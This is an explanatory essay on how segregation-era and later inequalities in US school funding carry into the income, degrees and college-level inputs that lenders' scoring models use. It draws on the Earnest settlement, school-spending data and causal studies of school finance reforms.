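# How past discrimination in schooling enters the income and credentials that selection systems use

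## What does it mean for a model input to carry past discrimination?

Lenders, employers and colleges choose among people they do not know using a few facts, such as income, degrees, test scores and the college attended. Statistical models now combine many of these facts into a score. All of these facts depend partly on schooling, and in the United States a school's funding long depended on the race of its pupils, at first by law and later because segregated districts paid for schools out of unequal local taxes. The resulting disadvantage can last long after the rules that caused it have ended, and can affect the information in a loan file decades later even if the file does not mention race. Sociologists, economists and lawyers have studied this problem under names including institutional racism, cumulative discrimination and systemic discrimination. There is still disagreement about how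 much of today's inequality it accounts for and what lenders or employers should do about it.

A hypothetical applicant, a 38-year-old Black woman, wants to refinance her student loans. Her application lists an income of $46,000, a bachelor's degree in business, and the name of a small public college near her hometown.

The applicant's mother started school in 1964, in a Southern county that ran separate and poorer schools for Black children. She could later afford to live only in a district with little property to tax, where the high school had no physics teacher and taught no mathematics beyond second-year algebra. The applicant went to that school. She wanted to study engineering but could not meet the entry requirements, so she took a business degree. Her admission-test score ruled out the state's main university, so she went to a different college. Her income comes from the office job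 that her degree and college got her.

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the text of a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, the company used inputs very like hers. Its models gave weight to degree type, the rank of the applicant's school and, in the refinancing model until September 2017, the "cohort default rate" of the applicant's college. The US Department of Education publishes that rate, which is the average rate of loan defaults associated with each college. The attorney general announced the settlement on 10 July 2025, according to *Disparate Impact Lives*, a law-firm briefing by Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025). Earnest denied the allegations.

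### Inputs, targets and proxies

An *input* is a piece of information about a person that a selection rule or model uses. The *target* is what the selector wants to know or predict, which for a lender is usually whether the borrower will repay. The lender can't observe repayment before making the loan, so it uses inputs in its place, and an input used this way is a *proxy*. A borrower's degree is a *credential*, a certified record of education, as are diplomas, grades, test scores and college names. The default rate of her college is a *group-average input* because it describes other people who went there, and the lender applies it to her regardless of her own payment record. A *selection criterion* turns inputs into a decision. It may be a minimum income, or a rule that a higher score earns a better interest rate, as it did at Earnest.

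A developer usually sets a model's weights by collecting the records of past borrowers, each with inputs and a known outcome, and finding the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. Our applicant's score therefore roughly reflects how earlier borrowers with similar files repaid their loans. If graduates of poor schools fell behind on their loans because they earned little, the fitted weights will lower her score for any traces of such schooling in her file. The records don't show whether a low income began with a bad school or some other way.

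Past discrimination can also enter a model through its target, the outcome it is trained to predict. Earnest's refinancing model started as a scorecard, for which people picked the variables and weights they expected to predict default. The attorney general alleged that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. A model built this way is trained to predict the judgement of past loan officers, so it will reproduce their prejudices along with their skill, whether or not either had much to do with repayment.

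### From a school budget to a loan file

The applicant's history has four steps, which can be numbered by their distance from the original decision:

1. First-order effect: officials give a school less money because of who attends it.
2. Second-order effect: its pupils learn less and leave with fewer or weaker credentials.
3. Third-order effect: they earn less as adults, and lenders and employers select against them on income and credentials.
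4. Fourth-order effect: they have less to spend on their own children, and can afford homes only where the schools are poor.

As a diagram, with each arrow meaning "affects":

funding decision → learning and credentials → income and selection → the children's resources → the children's schooling

Selection decisions reflect the effects of past discrimination and also add to them. A refused loan or a rejected job application lowers income further, and the next lender sees the lower figure.

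The last arrow leads back to a school, so the chain can form a loop. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, in *Affirmative Action in the 1980s* (1981), called this a "classic cycle": discrimination in education denies people the credentials for good jobs, discrimination in employment denies them the money for good housing, and discrimination in housing confines their families to districts with inferior schools. Such a loop can magnify small differences. *What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"* (2024), a theoretical paper, adds that the loop can also magnify a remedy, so money spent on one generation's schools should benefit the next generation too.

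A loop can also fade. If each generation passes on half of its disadvantage and there is no new discrimination, an eighth remains after three generations. A 2002 study by the economist Bruce Sacerdote, cited in the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), provides some historical evidence of fading. He found that the descendants of enslaved people caught up with the descendants of free Black people in literacy and occupation within two generations of the Civil War. He compared Black families with one another, so his result doesn't show how fast the gap with white families would close. Whether the loop magnifies disadvantage or fades depends on the strength of each link, and above all on how much school funding changes later earnings.

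Other causes also affect each step. Family and neighbourhood affect learning alongside the school. Employers may pay a Black graduate less than a white graduate with the same degree, which lowers income regardless of how the school was funded. Choices about what to study and whether to finish affect credentials, and choices about jobs and hours affect income. So some of the applicant's shortfall may have nothing to do with her school, and no one can tell from her file how much.

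Some of these other causes are themselves tied to discrimination. The mother's poverty, for example, helped to determine the neighbourhood. Choice is the most contested case. The National Research Council's panel accepted that individuals must answer for their actions, but argued that people also choose in response to the conditions around them. For example, workers who expect a poor return on skills have less reason to acquire them. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) tested a version of this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination*. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and let them choose how hard to work for pay from two companies. One company paid members of one group less for the same effort, and the other treated everybody alike. Participants who expected the unfair pay worked less, so they earned less from the fair company too. The experiment shows that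 this can happen, but it does not estimate how much of the real difference in schooling or earnings arises this way.

### Older names for the idea

Sociologists described the chain well before economists wrote formal models of it. *Institutional racism* (Delgado, 2024) recounts that until the 1960s most sociologists treated discrimination as the conscious act of prejudiced people and expected it to disappear when the prejudice did. In 1967 the activist Stokely Carmichael and the political scientist Charles V. Hamilton coined the term "institutional racism" to draw attention to how organisations work, whatever their members feel.

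The sociologist Joe R. Feagin then divided the concept in two. Direct institutionalised discrimination covers deliberate practices, such as estate agents steering Black buyers away from white areas. Indirect institutionalised discrimination covers practices that do harm whether or not anyone intends it. Lavelle and Feagin, in the encyclopedia entry *Institutional Racism*, illustrate it with school funding from local taxes. Poorer communities get poorer schools, and their children compete at a disadvantage for college places and jobs. Feagin and Douglas Lee Eckberg also used the name "past-in-present" discrimination, which fits our applicant's file well because her mother's segregated school can count against her even if no one at the lending company treated her badly.

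A National Research Council panel used the term "cumulative discrimination" for discrimination whose effects build up over time, whether across generations, across stages within one domain such as education, or from one domain to another. The applicant's file reflects all three. Her mother's schooling limited her own, a weak high school limited her choice of college, and both limited her pay. The panel stressed that discrimination against parents can hold children back even if the children never experience any themselves. It called its chapter "necessarily quite speculative" because very few researchers had traced an act of discrimination through to its later effects. Economists have since measured several of the links one at a time.

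### Three claims that need separate evidence

Delgado notes that sociologists who study indirect discrimination judge a practice mainly by its consequences, and take institutional racism to exist where results are unequal along racial lines. The Civil Rights Commission was more careful, and treated unequal numbers as a sign that discrimination may be present and that someone should investigate. The caution is right, because a statement like "income carries past discrimination" can mean three different things: that the input differs between groups, that discrimination caused the difference, or that the input mismeasures what the system is trying to predict, so that equally good prospects look unequal on paper.

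A researcher can show that an input differs between groups by comparing their averages. To show that unequal school funding caused the difference, she has to estimate what the input would have been if the schools had received equal money, for instance by comparing similar children whose schools were funded differently. She can test whether the input misstates one group's likely repayment or performance by following people after selection and checking whether the same income or test score goes with the same outcome in each group.

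Each of these can be true without the next. Workers aged 25 earn less on average than workers aged 50, and much of that gap comes from experience, so income can differ between groups without discrimination causing the gap. Suppose our applicant's entire shortfall does result from the schools that she and her mother attended. Discrimination then caused the difference, but she still earns $46,000, and that figure gives a lender accurate information about her ability to meet a monthly payment. Even the Commission, which was critical of neutral-looking rules, conceded that lenders need reasonable proof of ability to repay and that many jobs require educational qualifications.

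*The Accumulation of Disadvantages*, an essay in the California Law Review, discusses a 1969 Supreme Court case about Gaston County that involved a similar combination. The justices condemned the use of a literacy test for voters against Black citizens whom the authorities had denied equal schooling as children. That reasoning applies even if the test measured reading perfectly.

All three claims were true in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. Black employees were less likely to have one, partly because of discrimination in secondary schools, and the Court found that the diploma had no bearing on whether a person could do the work.

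Whether an input misstates anything depends on what the selector is using it to estimate. An applicant's test score at 17 may have been an accurate guide to how she would have coped with university calculus that autumn, but it was probably a poor guide to what she could have learned from a physics teacher. Bohren and colleagues argue that researchers who compare "equally qualified" people have to state which qualification they mean, because the answer changes what counts as discrimination. They also distinguish two ways in which earlier discrimination can affect a later decision. It can distort the signal, so that two people with the same skill get different scores, or it can alter the skill itself, because one of two equally promising people got worse schooling.

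If an input understates a disadvantaged group's skill, correcting the measurement makes selection more accurate and narrows the gap between groups. If poor schooling lowered the skill itself, better measurement will confirm the gap. Closing it then requires better schooling or a selector willing to give some weight to something besides the prediction.

### Why deleting race leaves the chain intact

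If a lender removes race from its records, or never collects it, its model will give the same score to any two applicants with identical files. The model therefore cannot engage in direct discrimination, the different treatment of people who differ only in group membership. But the rest of each file is unchanged. Race affected this applicant's history in 1964, when a county set the budget of her mother's school, and the effects reached the lender as an income, a degree and a college name. Deleting race from the data removes its direct effect on the score but leaves its indirect effect through school budgets and earnings.

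The dispute over Earnest's refinancing model centred on an input of this kind, a college's default rate. The rate contains no information about any applicant's race, but the attorney general alleged that using it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. She also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for such effects. A lender needs at least an estimate of applicants' race to run that test.

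Bohren and colleagues reproduced the problem in a second laboratory experiment. "Workers", randomly assigned to one of two groups, completed tasks. "Recommenders" predicted each worker's output from a signal that the researchers had biased upwards for one group and downwards for the other, and "evaluators" made their own predictions from the recommendations alone. When nobody could take group into account, predicted output differed greatly between the two groups, though the workers were equally productive on average. The gaps stayed about as large when participants knew the groups and exactly how the signal was biased. Recommenders corrected for part of the bias, and evaluators made no statistically significant correction. The experiment tested people's guesses about artificial groups, and a model with enough data on actual output could learn the correction if its developer allowed it to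 use group membership.

The Civil Rights Commission concluded in 1981 that colour-blind rules cannot stop a process that turns neutral acts into further discrimination, and that affirmative action, which deliberately takes race into account, was the only effective remedy. Its diagnosis is easier to defend than its claim about affirmative action, because there are other possible remedies. A lender can drop an input without considering any applicant's race, as Earnest agreed to do with the college default rate, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. A state can intervene earlier by changing what it spends on schools.

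## How unequal has school funding been, and is it still?

American public schools get roughly equal shares of their money from local school districts, which usually raise it through property taxes, and from the states. The federal government adds a smaller share, normally a tenth or less. In 1940, local taxes supplied 68% of districts' revenue, the states 30% and the federal government 2%, according to Reber, Deng and Goodman's *School Spending Equity Since 1976* (2026), a study from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. By 1980 the states were paying slightly more than the districts. The federal share grew after 1965, when Congress created Title I, a programme for districts with many poor children.

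A property tax raises more where property is worth more. If one district has $500,000 of taxable property per pupil and another has $100,000, a 1% tax raises $5,000 per pupil in the first and $1,000 in the second. State aid can make up the difference, and courts have been hearing arguments for half a century over whether it should. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled in the Rodriguez case that the US Constitution contains no right to education. Campaigners then turned to state constitutions, and most states have since changed how they divide school money, often under court order. Economists call these changes school finance reforms.

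State courts can't move money between states, however, and states differ widely in how much they spend. In the 2024 fiscal year, New York spent $31,918 per pupil and Idaho spent $11,060, according to the U.S. Census Bureau (2026).

### Separate schools, separate budgets

In the segregated South, state law required separate schools and white officials decided how to divide the money, a more direct cause of the gaps between Black and white schools than property values. States commonly distributed school funds to counties according to their total number of children, and counties could then spend the Black children's share on white schools. By the early 1900s Southern states had stopped most Black citizens from voting, so Black parents had little hope of removing the officials responsible. Many school boards also paid Black teachers less than white teachers for the same work. A federal appeals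 court ruled against this in 1940, in a case from Norfolk, Virginia.

Boozer, Krueger and Wolkon (1992), in *Race and School Quality Since Brown vs. Board of Education*, summarise earlier research by the economic historian Robert Margo and others on spending per pupil, class size and the length of the school year in Black and white schools. Black schools fell further behind white ones between 1890 and 1910 and made moderate gains from 1915 to 1925, but progress then stalled until the Great Depression. The gap shrank dramatically from the mid-1930s to the 1950s.

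The record gets thin after that. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) the Supreme Court declared school segregation unconstitutional, which gave states a motive to hide figures that might bring a lawsuit. Only a few went on publishing data on school resources by race. The Southern Education Reporting Service, a privately funded organisation, filled the gap until 1966.

*Brown* did little at first to change which schools children attended. Boozer and colleagues used a survey from around 1980 that asked Black adults whether their schools had been all Black or mostly Black. In the Southern and border states, virtually everyone who had been at school before 1954 had attended an all-Black school, and this share did not fall around the time of the ruling. It began to fall in 1964, when the Civil Rights Act barred federal aid to segregated institutions. In 1965 Congress greatly increased the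 aid that a district could lose. The share of Black pupils in the South attending schools where more than 90% of pupils belonged to minorities fell from 77.8% in 1968 to 24.7% in 1972.

### Whose schooling is in today's data?

A 60-year-old who applies for a loan in 2026 started first grade in about 1972, just as the South finished this rapid change. If her parents were between 20 and 40 when she was born, they started school between 1932 and 1952, and even a parent at the young end of that range would have finished twelfth grade in 1964. So if the family is Black and Southern, she probably attended a school that was at least partly integrated, while her parents almost certainly attended segregated schools.

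The same arithmetic works for other ages, assuming that everyone starts school at six:

| Age in 2026 | Own schooling | Parents started school |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1962–1974 | 1922–1942 |
| 60 | 1972–1984 | 1932–1952 |
| 38 | 1994–2006 | 1954–1974 |
| 25 | 2007–2019 | 1967–1987 |

Legal segregation directly affects the application files of many Black Southerners who are now 70, because they spent at least their first six years of school in segregated schools. For most applicants who are still paying off a mortgage or student loan, the effect comes through a parent. For a 25-year-old, it comes mainly through grandparents and may have faded. The parents of Black 60-year-olds went to school while the gap in resources was closing, so they were less disadvantaged than Black Southerners who started school in 1910. The history also affects white applicants' files, because their parents and grandparents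 attended the schools that got the extra money.

None of this covers families outside the South. Segregation rose in the Northeast while it was falling in the South, and by 1989 the Northeast's Black pupils were more racially isolated than those in any other region. Their schools' budgets depended on the general system of local taxes and state aid.

### Dollars spent since 1976

Many people believe this system still gives less money to schools with many poor or non-white pupils. Reber and colleagues tested this with district records from 1976 to 2021. They sorted districts into five groups, each with 20% of the nation's pupils, once by child poverty and once by the share of non-white pupils. They then compared the groups' average spending per pupil in 2020 dollars, excluding spending on buildings and debt.

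The least white fifth of districts spent the most per pupil in every year. In 1976 it spent $7,785 per pupil, while the whitest fifth spent $6,151. In 2020 the figures were $17,660 and $14,397. The richest and poorest districts both spent more than those in between. The poorest fifth fell behind the richest in the 1980s, caught up around 2000, and by 2020 spent about $1,300 more per pupil.

Two things shrink the advantage of mostly non-white districts. They tend to be in places with high wages, so a teacher costs them more. When Reber and colleagues adjusted the 2020 figures for the wages of college-educated workers in each area, the least white fifth came out at $16,160 and the whitest at $15,638. The other is New York City, a single district with around a million pupils and very high spending. Without it, the adjusted average for the least white fifth drops to $14,675, nearly $1,000 *below*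 the whitest. In earlier years the adjusted gap often favoured white districts even with New York included. So a fair reading for a 60-year-old's school days is that mostly non-white districts spent more dollars, and could often buy less with them. (The wage data begin in 1997, and the authors applied that year's values to all earlier ones.)

High-poverty districts tend to be in states that spend little. Reber and colleagues measured this by splitting each district's spending into its state's average and its difference from that average. In 2020, the difference from the state average was $2,371 higher for the poorest fifth than for the richest. But the poorest fifth's states spent $1,084 less on average than the richest fifth's, which reduced the poorest fifth's overall advantage to $1,287.

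Comparing only the richest and poorest fifths of districts also leaves out the group that spends the least, the second-poorest fifth. These districts spent $12,996 per pupil in 2020, almost $3,000 less than the richest fifth, mostly because so many of them are in low-spending states. The applicant in the hypothetical loan file, from a Southern district with little property to tax, could easily have gone to school in one of them.

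Recessions temporarily widen the funding gap between districts. After 2009, when today's 25-year-old applicants were in primary school, spending fell by a little more than $200 per pupil in the richest fifth of districts and by around $500 to $700 in the others. Poorer districts rely more on state aid, and state budgets fell further than property tax revenue did.

This appears to conflict with a 2019 claim by the research group EdBuild that mostly white districts get $23 billion more than mostly non-white ones. Reber and colleagues rebuilt EdBuild's calculation for the 2015–16 school year and changed one choice at a time. EdBuild counted only state and local revenue, adjusted it for the local cost of living, and published a gap of $2,226 per pupil. The table uses the Brookings data to show the gap under other choices. A positive number means that mostly white districts had more.

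| Adjustment for local prices | State and local revenue | All current spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | $1,971 | $1,144 |
| Wages of college-educated workers | $1,475 | $526 |
| None | −$563 | −$1,324 |

All six numbers describe almost exactly the same districts in the same year. The $526 figure is probably the best measure of what a pupil's school could buy, since it includes federal money and uses the wages that districts have to compete with. It amounts to a gap of about 4% or 5% in favour of white districts, in a decade when the recession had hit non-white districts especially hard. EdBuild's first choice, which leaves out federal aid, is also defensible. Bellwether's *The Fine Print*, a newsletter from an education consultancy, points out that state lawmakers control state and local money, and that federal law intends federal money as a supplement. Revenue without federal aid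 is therefore a good measure of what states are doing, though a poor one of what children got.

The Brookings data have gaps that might matter here. They leave out spending on buildings, which some evidence suggests states fund less fairly. They also average spending across whole districts, and many Southern districts cover an entire county, so a county could spend more on its white schools than on its Black schools without the data showing it. *Unpacking Racial Disparities in School Spending* (Baker and Losen, 2026) cites a study of spending by school, which found that differences between districts account for 91% of the Black–white gap in the Northeast, but differences within districts play a larger role in the South and West. It also cites a 2024 report on districts still under desegregation orders or agreements. In 44% of these districts, spending was lower at schools where more of the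 pupils were Black.

### Dollars compared with need

Baker and Losen think that comparing dollars is the wrong way to measure inequality in funding, even after adjusting for wages. A school where most children are poor or still learning English has to spend more to get them to the same level, so equal spending gives its pupils a worse chance. They instead use a cost model, which draws on data on districts' spending, pupils, wages, size and test scores to estimate how much each district would need to spend for its pupils to reach the national average in reading and mathematics. They then divide each district's actual spending by this estimate. A district at 1.0 has adequate funding by this measure, and one at 0.5 has half of what it needs.

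Baker and Losen's results are almost the reverse of the Brookings results, although they agree that districts with more poor, Black or Hispanic pupils tend to spend more. Within a state, a district with only Black pupils would spend about $3,200 more per pupil than one with none, holding constant the year, the district's size and its share of disabled pupils. But its spending as a share of estimated need would be 77 percentage points lower. Districts with no children in poverty spent about 50% more than their estimated need, while districts where 60% of children were poor spent about half of theirs.

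The Albert Shanker Institute, whose board is chaired by the president of a national teachers' union, publishes yearly reports built on the same model, and Baker is one of their authors. The 2021 edition estimated that spending was 21% below the adequate level in the typical Black pupil's district and 21% above it in the average white pupil's district. In the 2026 edition, Black pupils were twice as likely as white pupils to live in districts below the adequate level, and three times as likely to live in "chronically underfunded" ones, the fifth of districts furthest below it. According to the institute's announcement, *States pull back despite evidence that "money matters"*, ten states have about two thirds of the pupils in these districts but only a third of the country's pupils. All of the ten except Nevada segregated their schools by law until *Brown*. They also include some of the country's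 poorest states, so this alone can't show that segregation is the reason.

Reber and colleagues accept that poor districts need more money, but note that critics have found significant problems with models that estimate how much. Few very poor districts have ever reached average scores, so it's hard to know what that would cost. Baker and Losen reply that their ratio explains nearly 40% of the variation in test scores between districts, while spending alone explains about 5%, and districts that spend more tend to score lower. I would expect some of the ratio's fit even if money made no difference, because estimated need rises with child poverty, and poor children tend to score lower whatever their schools spend.

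Spending per pupil shows whether governments still give schools less because of who attends them. Since 1976 they mostly haven't, on average, although adjusting for wages brings those schools' spending advantage close to zero or below it. Spending relative to need shows whether schools make up for what children lack at home. Mostly they don't, and part of what those children lack stems from their parents' schooling and wages. A pupil from a district that spends an average amount but needs twice as much will probably leave with weaker credentials, even though nobody cut the budget because of race.

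### What the reforms changed

Early school finance reforms did less for poor children than their supporters hoped. A 1998 study found that court-ordered reforms cut the inequality of spending within states by 19% to 34% between 1972 and 1997. But Reber and colleagues show that by 1976 the poorest districts were already among the higher spenders in their states, so raising spending in the lowest-spending districts often helped other districts instead. Spending within states shifted strongly towards poor districts only after the mid-1990s, when lawsuits began to challenge whether funding was adequate and not merely equal.

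Rauscher and Fiel (2025), in *Slow Progress*, asked whether the reforms also narrowed gaps by race. They compiled reforms in 40 states between 1990 and 2017, selected those that did most for low-income districts, and tracked funding until 2022. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in funding after a state's reform with the change over the same period in states that had not reformed. They counted only state and local revenue, as EdBuild did.

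The reforms worked as intended on income. According to the summary of *School finance reforms made funding more equal by income, but not by race* (2026), the early reforms raised revenue by over $500 more per pupil in low-income districts than in high-income ones, and the difference was over $1,300 when reforms through 2017 were included. The pattern for race was the opposite. With reforms through 2017 included, revenue rose by $740 more per pupil in districts with few Black pupils than in districts with many, and by $1,100 more in districts with few Hispanic pupils.

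AERA, the journal's publisher, gives the same $1,300 for income in its press release, *State School Finance Reforms Increased Racial and Ethnic Funding Inequities* (2025), but $900 and $1,000 for race. Neither text explains the difference, and none of the four race figures should be relied on. Reber and colleagues describe the study's estimates for race as statistically insignificant and imprecise, which means that the data are compatible with no effect. Reforms aimed at income have not been shown to narrow racial gaps, and it remains uncertain whether they widened them.

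School finance reforms that help poor districts do little for Black and Hispanic pupils because race and income overlap only partly. Many poor districts are mostly white, and some mostly Black districts are not poor enough to qualify for the extra money. Legislators also often add "hold harmless" clauses, which guarantee that no district loses funds, and rich districts can raise their own taxes to stay ahead. Rauscher and Fiel found that the results depended on how segregated a state was before the reforms. Where Black and Hispanic pupils were concentrated in poorly funded districts, the reforms failed to narrow even the funding gap between rich and poor districts. In less segregated states, the reforms raised funding for districts with many Black or Hispanic pupils, but districts with few gained about as much.

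## How much does school funding change later education and earnings?

Pupils at well-funded schools often do well in later life, but this may be because they also tend to have richer parents. To isolate the effect of funding, a researcher needs to compare children who differ only in how much their schools spent. Officials don't set school budgets at random, so economists look for events, such as court orders, that changed how much some schools spent for reasons unrelated to the children.

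The dispute over whether school funding matters goes back to the Coleman Report of 1966, the first large national study of American schools, led by the sociologist James Coleman. It found almost no relationship between a school's spending per pupil and its test scores. In 1986 the economist Eric Hanushek reviewed later studies and reached a similar conclusion. Many people inferred that extra money for schools was wasted.

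### Why simple comparisons mislead

Simple comparisons of better- and worse-funded schools can overstate or understate the effect of money. Rich areas can raise more for their schools, and their children would probably do well anyway, which makes money look more useful than it is. But governments also send extra money to struggling schools, for example through Title I. When a district's families get poorer, its aid may go up while its test scores go down, making the money look useless or even harmful.

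Jackson, Johnson and Persico (2015), in *The Effects of School Spending on Educational and Economic Outcomes*, found both biases in the same data. They first predicted each child's adult wages and chance of finishing high school from family and community background, without using school spending. When they compared districts with one another, children in higher-spending districts had better predicted outcomes. When they followed the same districts over time, spending tended to rise as predicted outcomes got worse. Tracking districts' budgets and results over time therefore tends to underestimate the effect of spending. Their ordinary regressions gave effects close to zero.

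Reber and Goodman (2025), in *A State-Level Perspective on School Spending and Educational Outcomes*, compared states in the 2018–19 school year and found only a weak relationship between spending and either test scores or dropout rates. They argue that states' budgets differ so much that a strong effect of money should be visible. Weber, in *NEPC Review*, replied that state averages hide large differences within each state and can't show what the money caused. I agree with Weber on cause, since states also differ in poverty and teacher costs. But the comparison is a useful warning that higher spending doesn't guarantee good results.

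### Black schools and Black wages under segregation

Spending gaps between Black and white pupils in the segregated South were far larger than any since. In 1930 a typical Southern county spent $9 a year on each Black pupil and $61 on each white pupil. In *Separate and Unequal in the Labor Market*, Carruthers and Wanamaker (2017) estimated that equal schools would have reduced the wage gap between Black and white Southerners in 1940 by 29% to 48%. Their earlier working paper (Carruthers and Wanamaker 2016), which describes the method in full, gave a range of 40% to 51%.

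Carruthers and Wanamaker used the 1940 census, the first to record individual earnings, to study 11,394 men aged 18 to 25 in ten Southern states. Men that young had usually not moved far from where they went to school, so the researchers could match each man to records of his county's schools for his race. Black men earned about 41% less per week than white men. Among men of the same age, in similar local economies, with the same years of schooling from equally good schools, the gap was about 17%.

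A simulation of equal schools assigned the Black and white schools in each county that county's average quality. It also assumed, based on earlier research on school building, that better schools would keep pupils in school longer. In the simulation, Black men had about 1.2 more years of schooling and white men about 0.4 fewer. Much of the wage gap remained, partly because Black families were concentrated in counties that had little to spend on any schools.

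The counties with the worst Black schools may also have had the most prejudiced employers, in which case the method would count the effect of employers' discrimination as an effect of schools. Carruthers and Wanamaker tested for this using Black men who had moved to another county since 1935, whose employers had no connection with their old school board. The unexplained gap in weekly wages was almost identical. This is only partly reassuring, because the men had moved 83 miles on average and many probably found similar attitudes in their new counties.

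In two 1992 papers on the decades after 1940, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared the wages of adults who had grown up in states with better or worse schools. They found that improvements in the South's segregated Black schools accounted for 20% of the narrowing of the racial earnings gap between 1960 and 1980, according to Rothstein and Schanzenbach's *Does Money Still Matter?* (2021). The average number of pupils per teacher in those schools fell from around 60 in 1915 to around 30 in 1966. The economists John Donohue and James Heckman argued in 1991 that Black wages had jumped in the 1960s, which fits new federal laws against discrimination better than it fits schools that had been improving for decades. Both accounts can be right, since Card and Krueger's estimate leaves 80% of the narrowing to other causes.

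Better schooling raises earnings only if employers will hire the people who have it. Between 1913 and 1932, a fund set up by the Chicago businessman Julius Rosenwald helped build nearly 5,000 schools for Black children, mostly in the rural South. Mohammed and Mohnen (2025), in *Black Economic Progress in the Jim Crow South*, traced about 49,000 Black people from the 1920 census to the 1940 census. They compared those whose counties had many places in Rosenwald schools with those whose counties had few.

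Growing up in a county with enough school places for every rural Black child, instead of none, added about 0.9 years of schooling for men and 0.8 for women born between 1910 and 1914. The women worked in occupations that typically paid 13% more, and most of their gains in white-collar work came from teaching. The men's occupations typically paid 5% more, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Neither men nor women made gains in clerical, sales or skilled craft jobs, even though the typical white clerk or salesperson had no more than 12 years of education.

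Mohammed and Mohnen conclude that barriers in the job market limited how much schooling could help Black workers. But for men, they measured what an occupation typically paid, not each man's own wage, so they would miss any increase in pay within the same occupation. The estimated gain in schooling also shrinks and is no longer statistically significant in a stricter comparison between people of different ages from the same county.

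Apartheid South Africa is a similar case, because white officials controlled the budgets of Black schools and the law restricted where Black families could live. In a 1999 paper, Anne Case and Motohiro Yogo found that Black men from districts with fewer pupils per teacher earned more from each additional year of schooling.

### What court orders reveal

Jackson and colleagues used school finance reforms to separate money from family background. Courts overturned the school funding systems of 28 states between 1971 and 2010, at different times and with different remedies. A court order changes a district's budget suddenly, and a child's age when it arrives is a matter of luck. Their method had four steps:

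1. They predicted how much each district's spending would change after a court order. The prediction came from similar districts in *other* states that faced the same kind of reform, so nothing peculiar to the district itself could affect it. On average, spending in the poorest tenth of districts rose by about $580 per pupil over the ten years after an order.
2. They took 15,353 people born between 1955 and 1985 from a long-running national survey, which had followed them from childhood until 2011, and matched each to the school district of their earliest known address.
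3. They compared people from the same district who were of different ages when the order came. Someone who was already 18 got nothing from it, someone who was 11 got several years of better-funded schooling, and someone who was 4 got all twelve. This is called an event study. If money matters, results should be flat among those too old to benefit and then improve with each extra year of exposure, with larger improvements in districts where the predicted increase was larger. That is the pattern they found.
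4. They used the reforms as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes spending but has no other route to the outcome.

The last step amounts to a division:

effect of spending = change in wages due to the reform ÷ change in spending due to the reform

If a reform gave younger children 5% more school spending than their older neighbours had received, and the younger children went on to earn 3.6% more, each extra 1% of spending would have raised their wages by about 0.7%. This calculation excludes the ordinary variation in budgets, which reflects local wealth and need.

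The table shows Jackson and colleagues' estimates of the effect of spending 10% more in each of the twelve school years. They counted children as poor if their family's income was below twice the poverty line in any year of childhood.

| Adult outcome | All children | Poor children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of education | +0.27 | +0.43 | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Hourly wage | +7.25% | +9.5% | +4.3% (not significant) |
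| Chance of being in poverty in a given year | −3.67 points | −6.8 points | small (not significant) |

The schools seem to have spent the money on teaching. A 10% increase came with about 5% fewer pupils per teacher, 2% higher base salaries for teachers and one more day in the school year.

The main threat to this method is another change that happened at the same time as the court orders. Jackson and colleagues controlled for many of the likely ones, including school desegregation, food stamps and the preschool programme Head Start. They also found no significant effect of spending when a person was under 5 or over 19, ages at which it should have had none. A separate test with census data, which used differences between states, implied that 10% more spending raises earnings by about 5% or 6%.

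The estimates are imprecise, however. For poor children, the data are compatible with a wage gain of 0.8% to 18%. Jackson and colleagues also calculate that spending about 23% more on poor children would eliminate the gap in years of schooling between them and other children. This extrapolates well beyond most of the evidence, since the average predicted increase in spending was only 5%. Extra spending may also have less effect as budgets grow.

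### Later reforms

By 1990, earlier reforms had removed many of the worst inequalities, so further money might have achieved less. Rothstein and Schanzenbach tested this on reforms in 26 states between 1990 and 2011, which raised average annual revenue by $839 per pupil. They used census survey data on people due to finish high school between 1992 and 2010, comparing those who had more school years left when the reform came with those in the same state who had fewer.

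Ten years of exposure to school funding reforms raised the share of students who finished high school by 2 percentage points and annual earnings at ages 26 to 39 by about 3.6%. The effects on education were larger for Black students, whose high school completion rose by 3.4 points and college attendance by 6.7 points. Their earnings did not rise more than white people's did, so the reforms seem to have narrowed the racial gap in credentials without clearly narrowing the gap in pay, at least before age 40.

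Rothstein and Schanzenbach estimate that each dollar spent produced $1.50 in extra earnings by age 39, or $2.90 if the gain lasts until 62. Puzzlingly, earnings dipped slightly for the first groups to leave school after a reform. When they include this dip, the return by age 39 falls to $1.12. Their data don't record where people went to school, so they used state of birth instead. About a fifth of children live in another state, which probably makes the estimates too low.

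Earnings effects take decades to appear, so most studies measure test scores or college entry. Jackson and Mackevicius (2024) pooled the causal studies in a meta-analysis, *What Impacts Can We Expect from School Spending Policy?*, and found that $1,000 more per pupil for four years raises test scores by 0.0316 standard deviations and college-going by 2.8 percentage points. The gain in scores would move a pupil only from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The effect on college-going is more noticeable, and Jackson and colleagues cite other research in which a programme's long-run benefits did not show up in test scores.

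### How much depends on how schools spend the money

Hanushek and Danielle Handel reviewed many of the same studies and found a higher average effect than Jackson and Mackevicius did, at 0.056 standard deviations, according to *Making Money Matter* (2023), a brief from the education advocacy group ExcelinEd. But they object to treating any average as a forecast, because each study measures the effect of a particular kind of money in a particular place, and the results vary widely. A brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an example from their review in which unrestricted money raised young children's mathematics scores by more than the median effect but did much less for reading or for mathematics at age 17.

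Jackson and Mackevicius accept much of this. In *The Distribution of School Spending Impacts* (2021), an earlier version of the work, they estimated that real differences between settings account for 76% to 88% of the variation in results, and chance for the rest. They also estimated that a four-year increase in spending would improve test scores or educational attainment more than 90% of the time. So the two sides mostly agree that money usually helps and that it is hard to predict how much.

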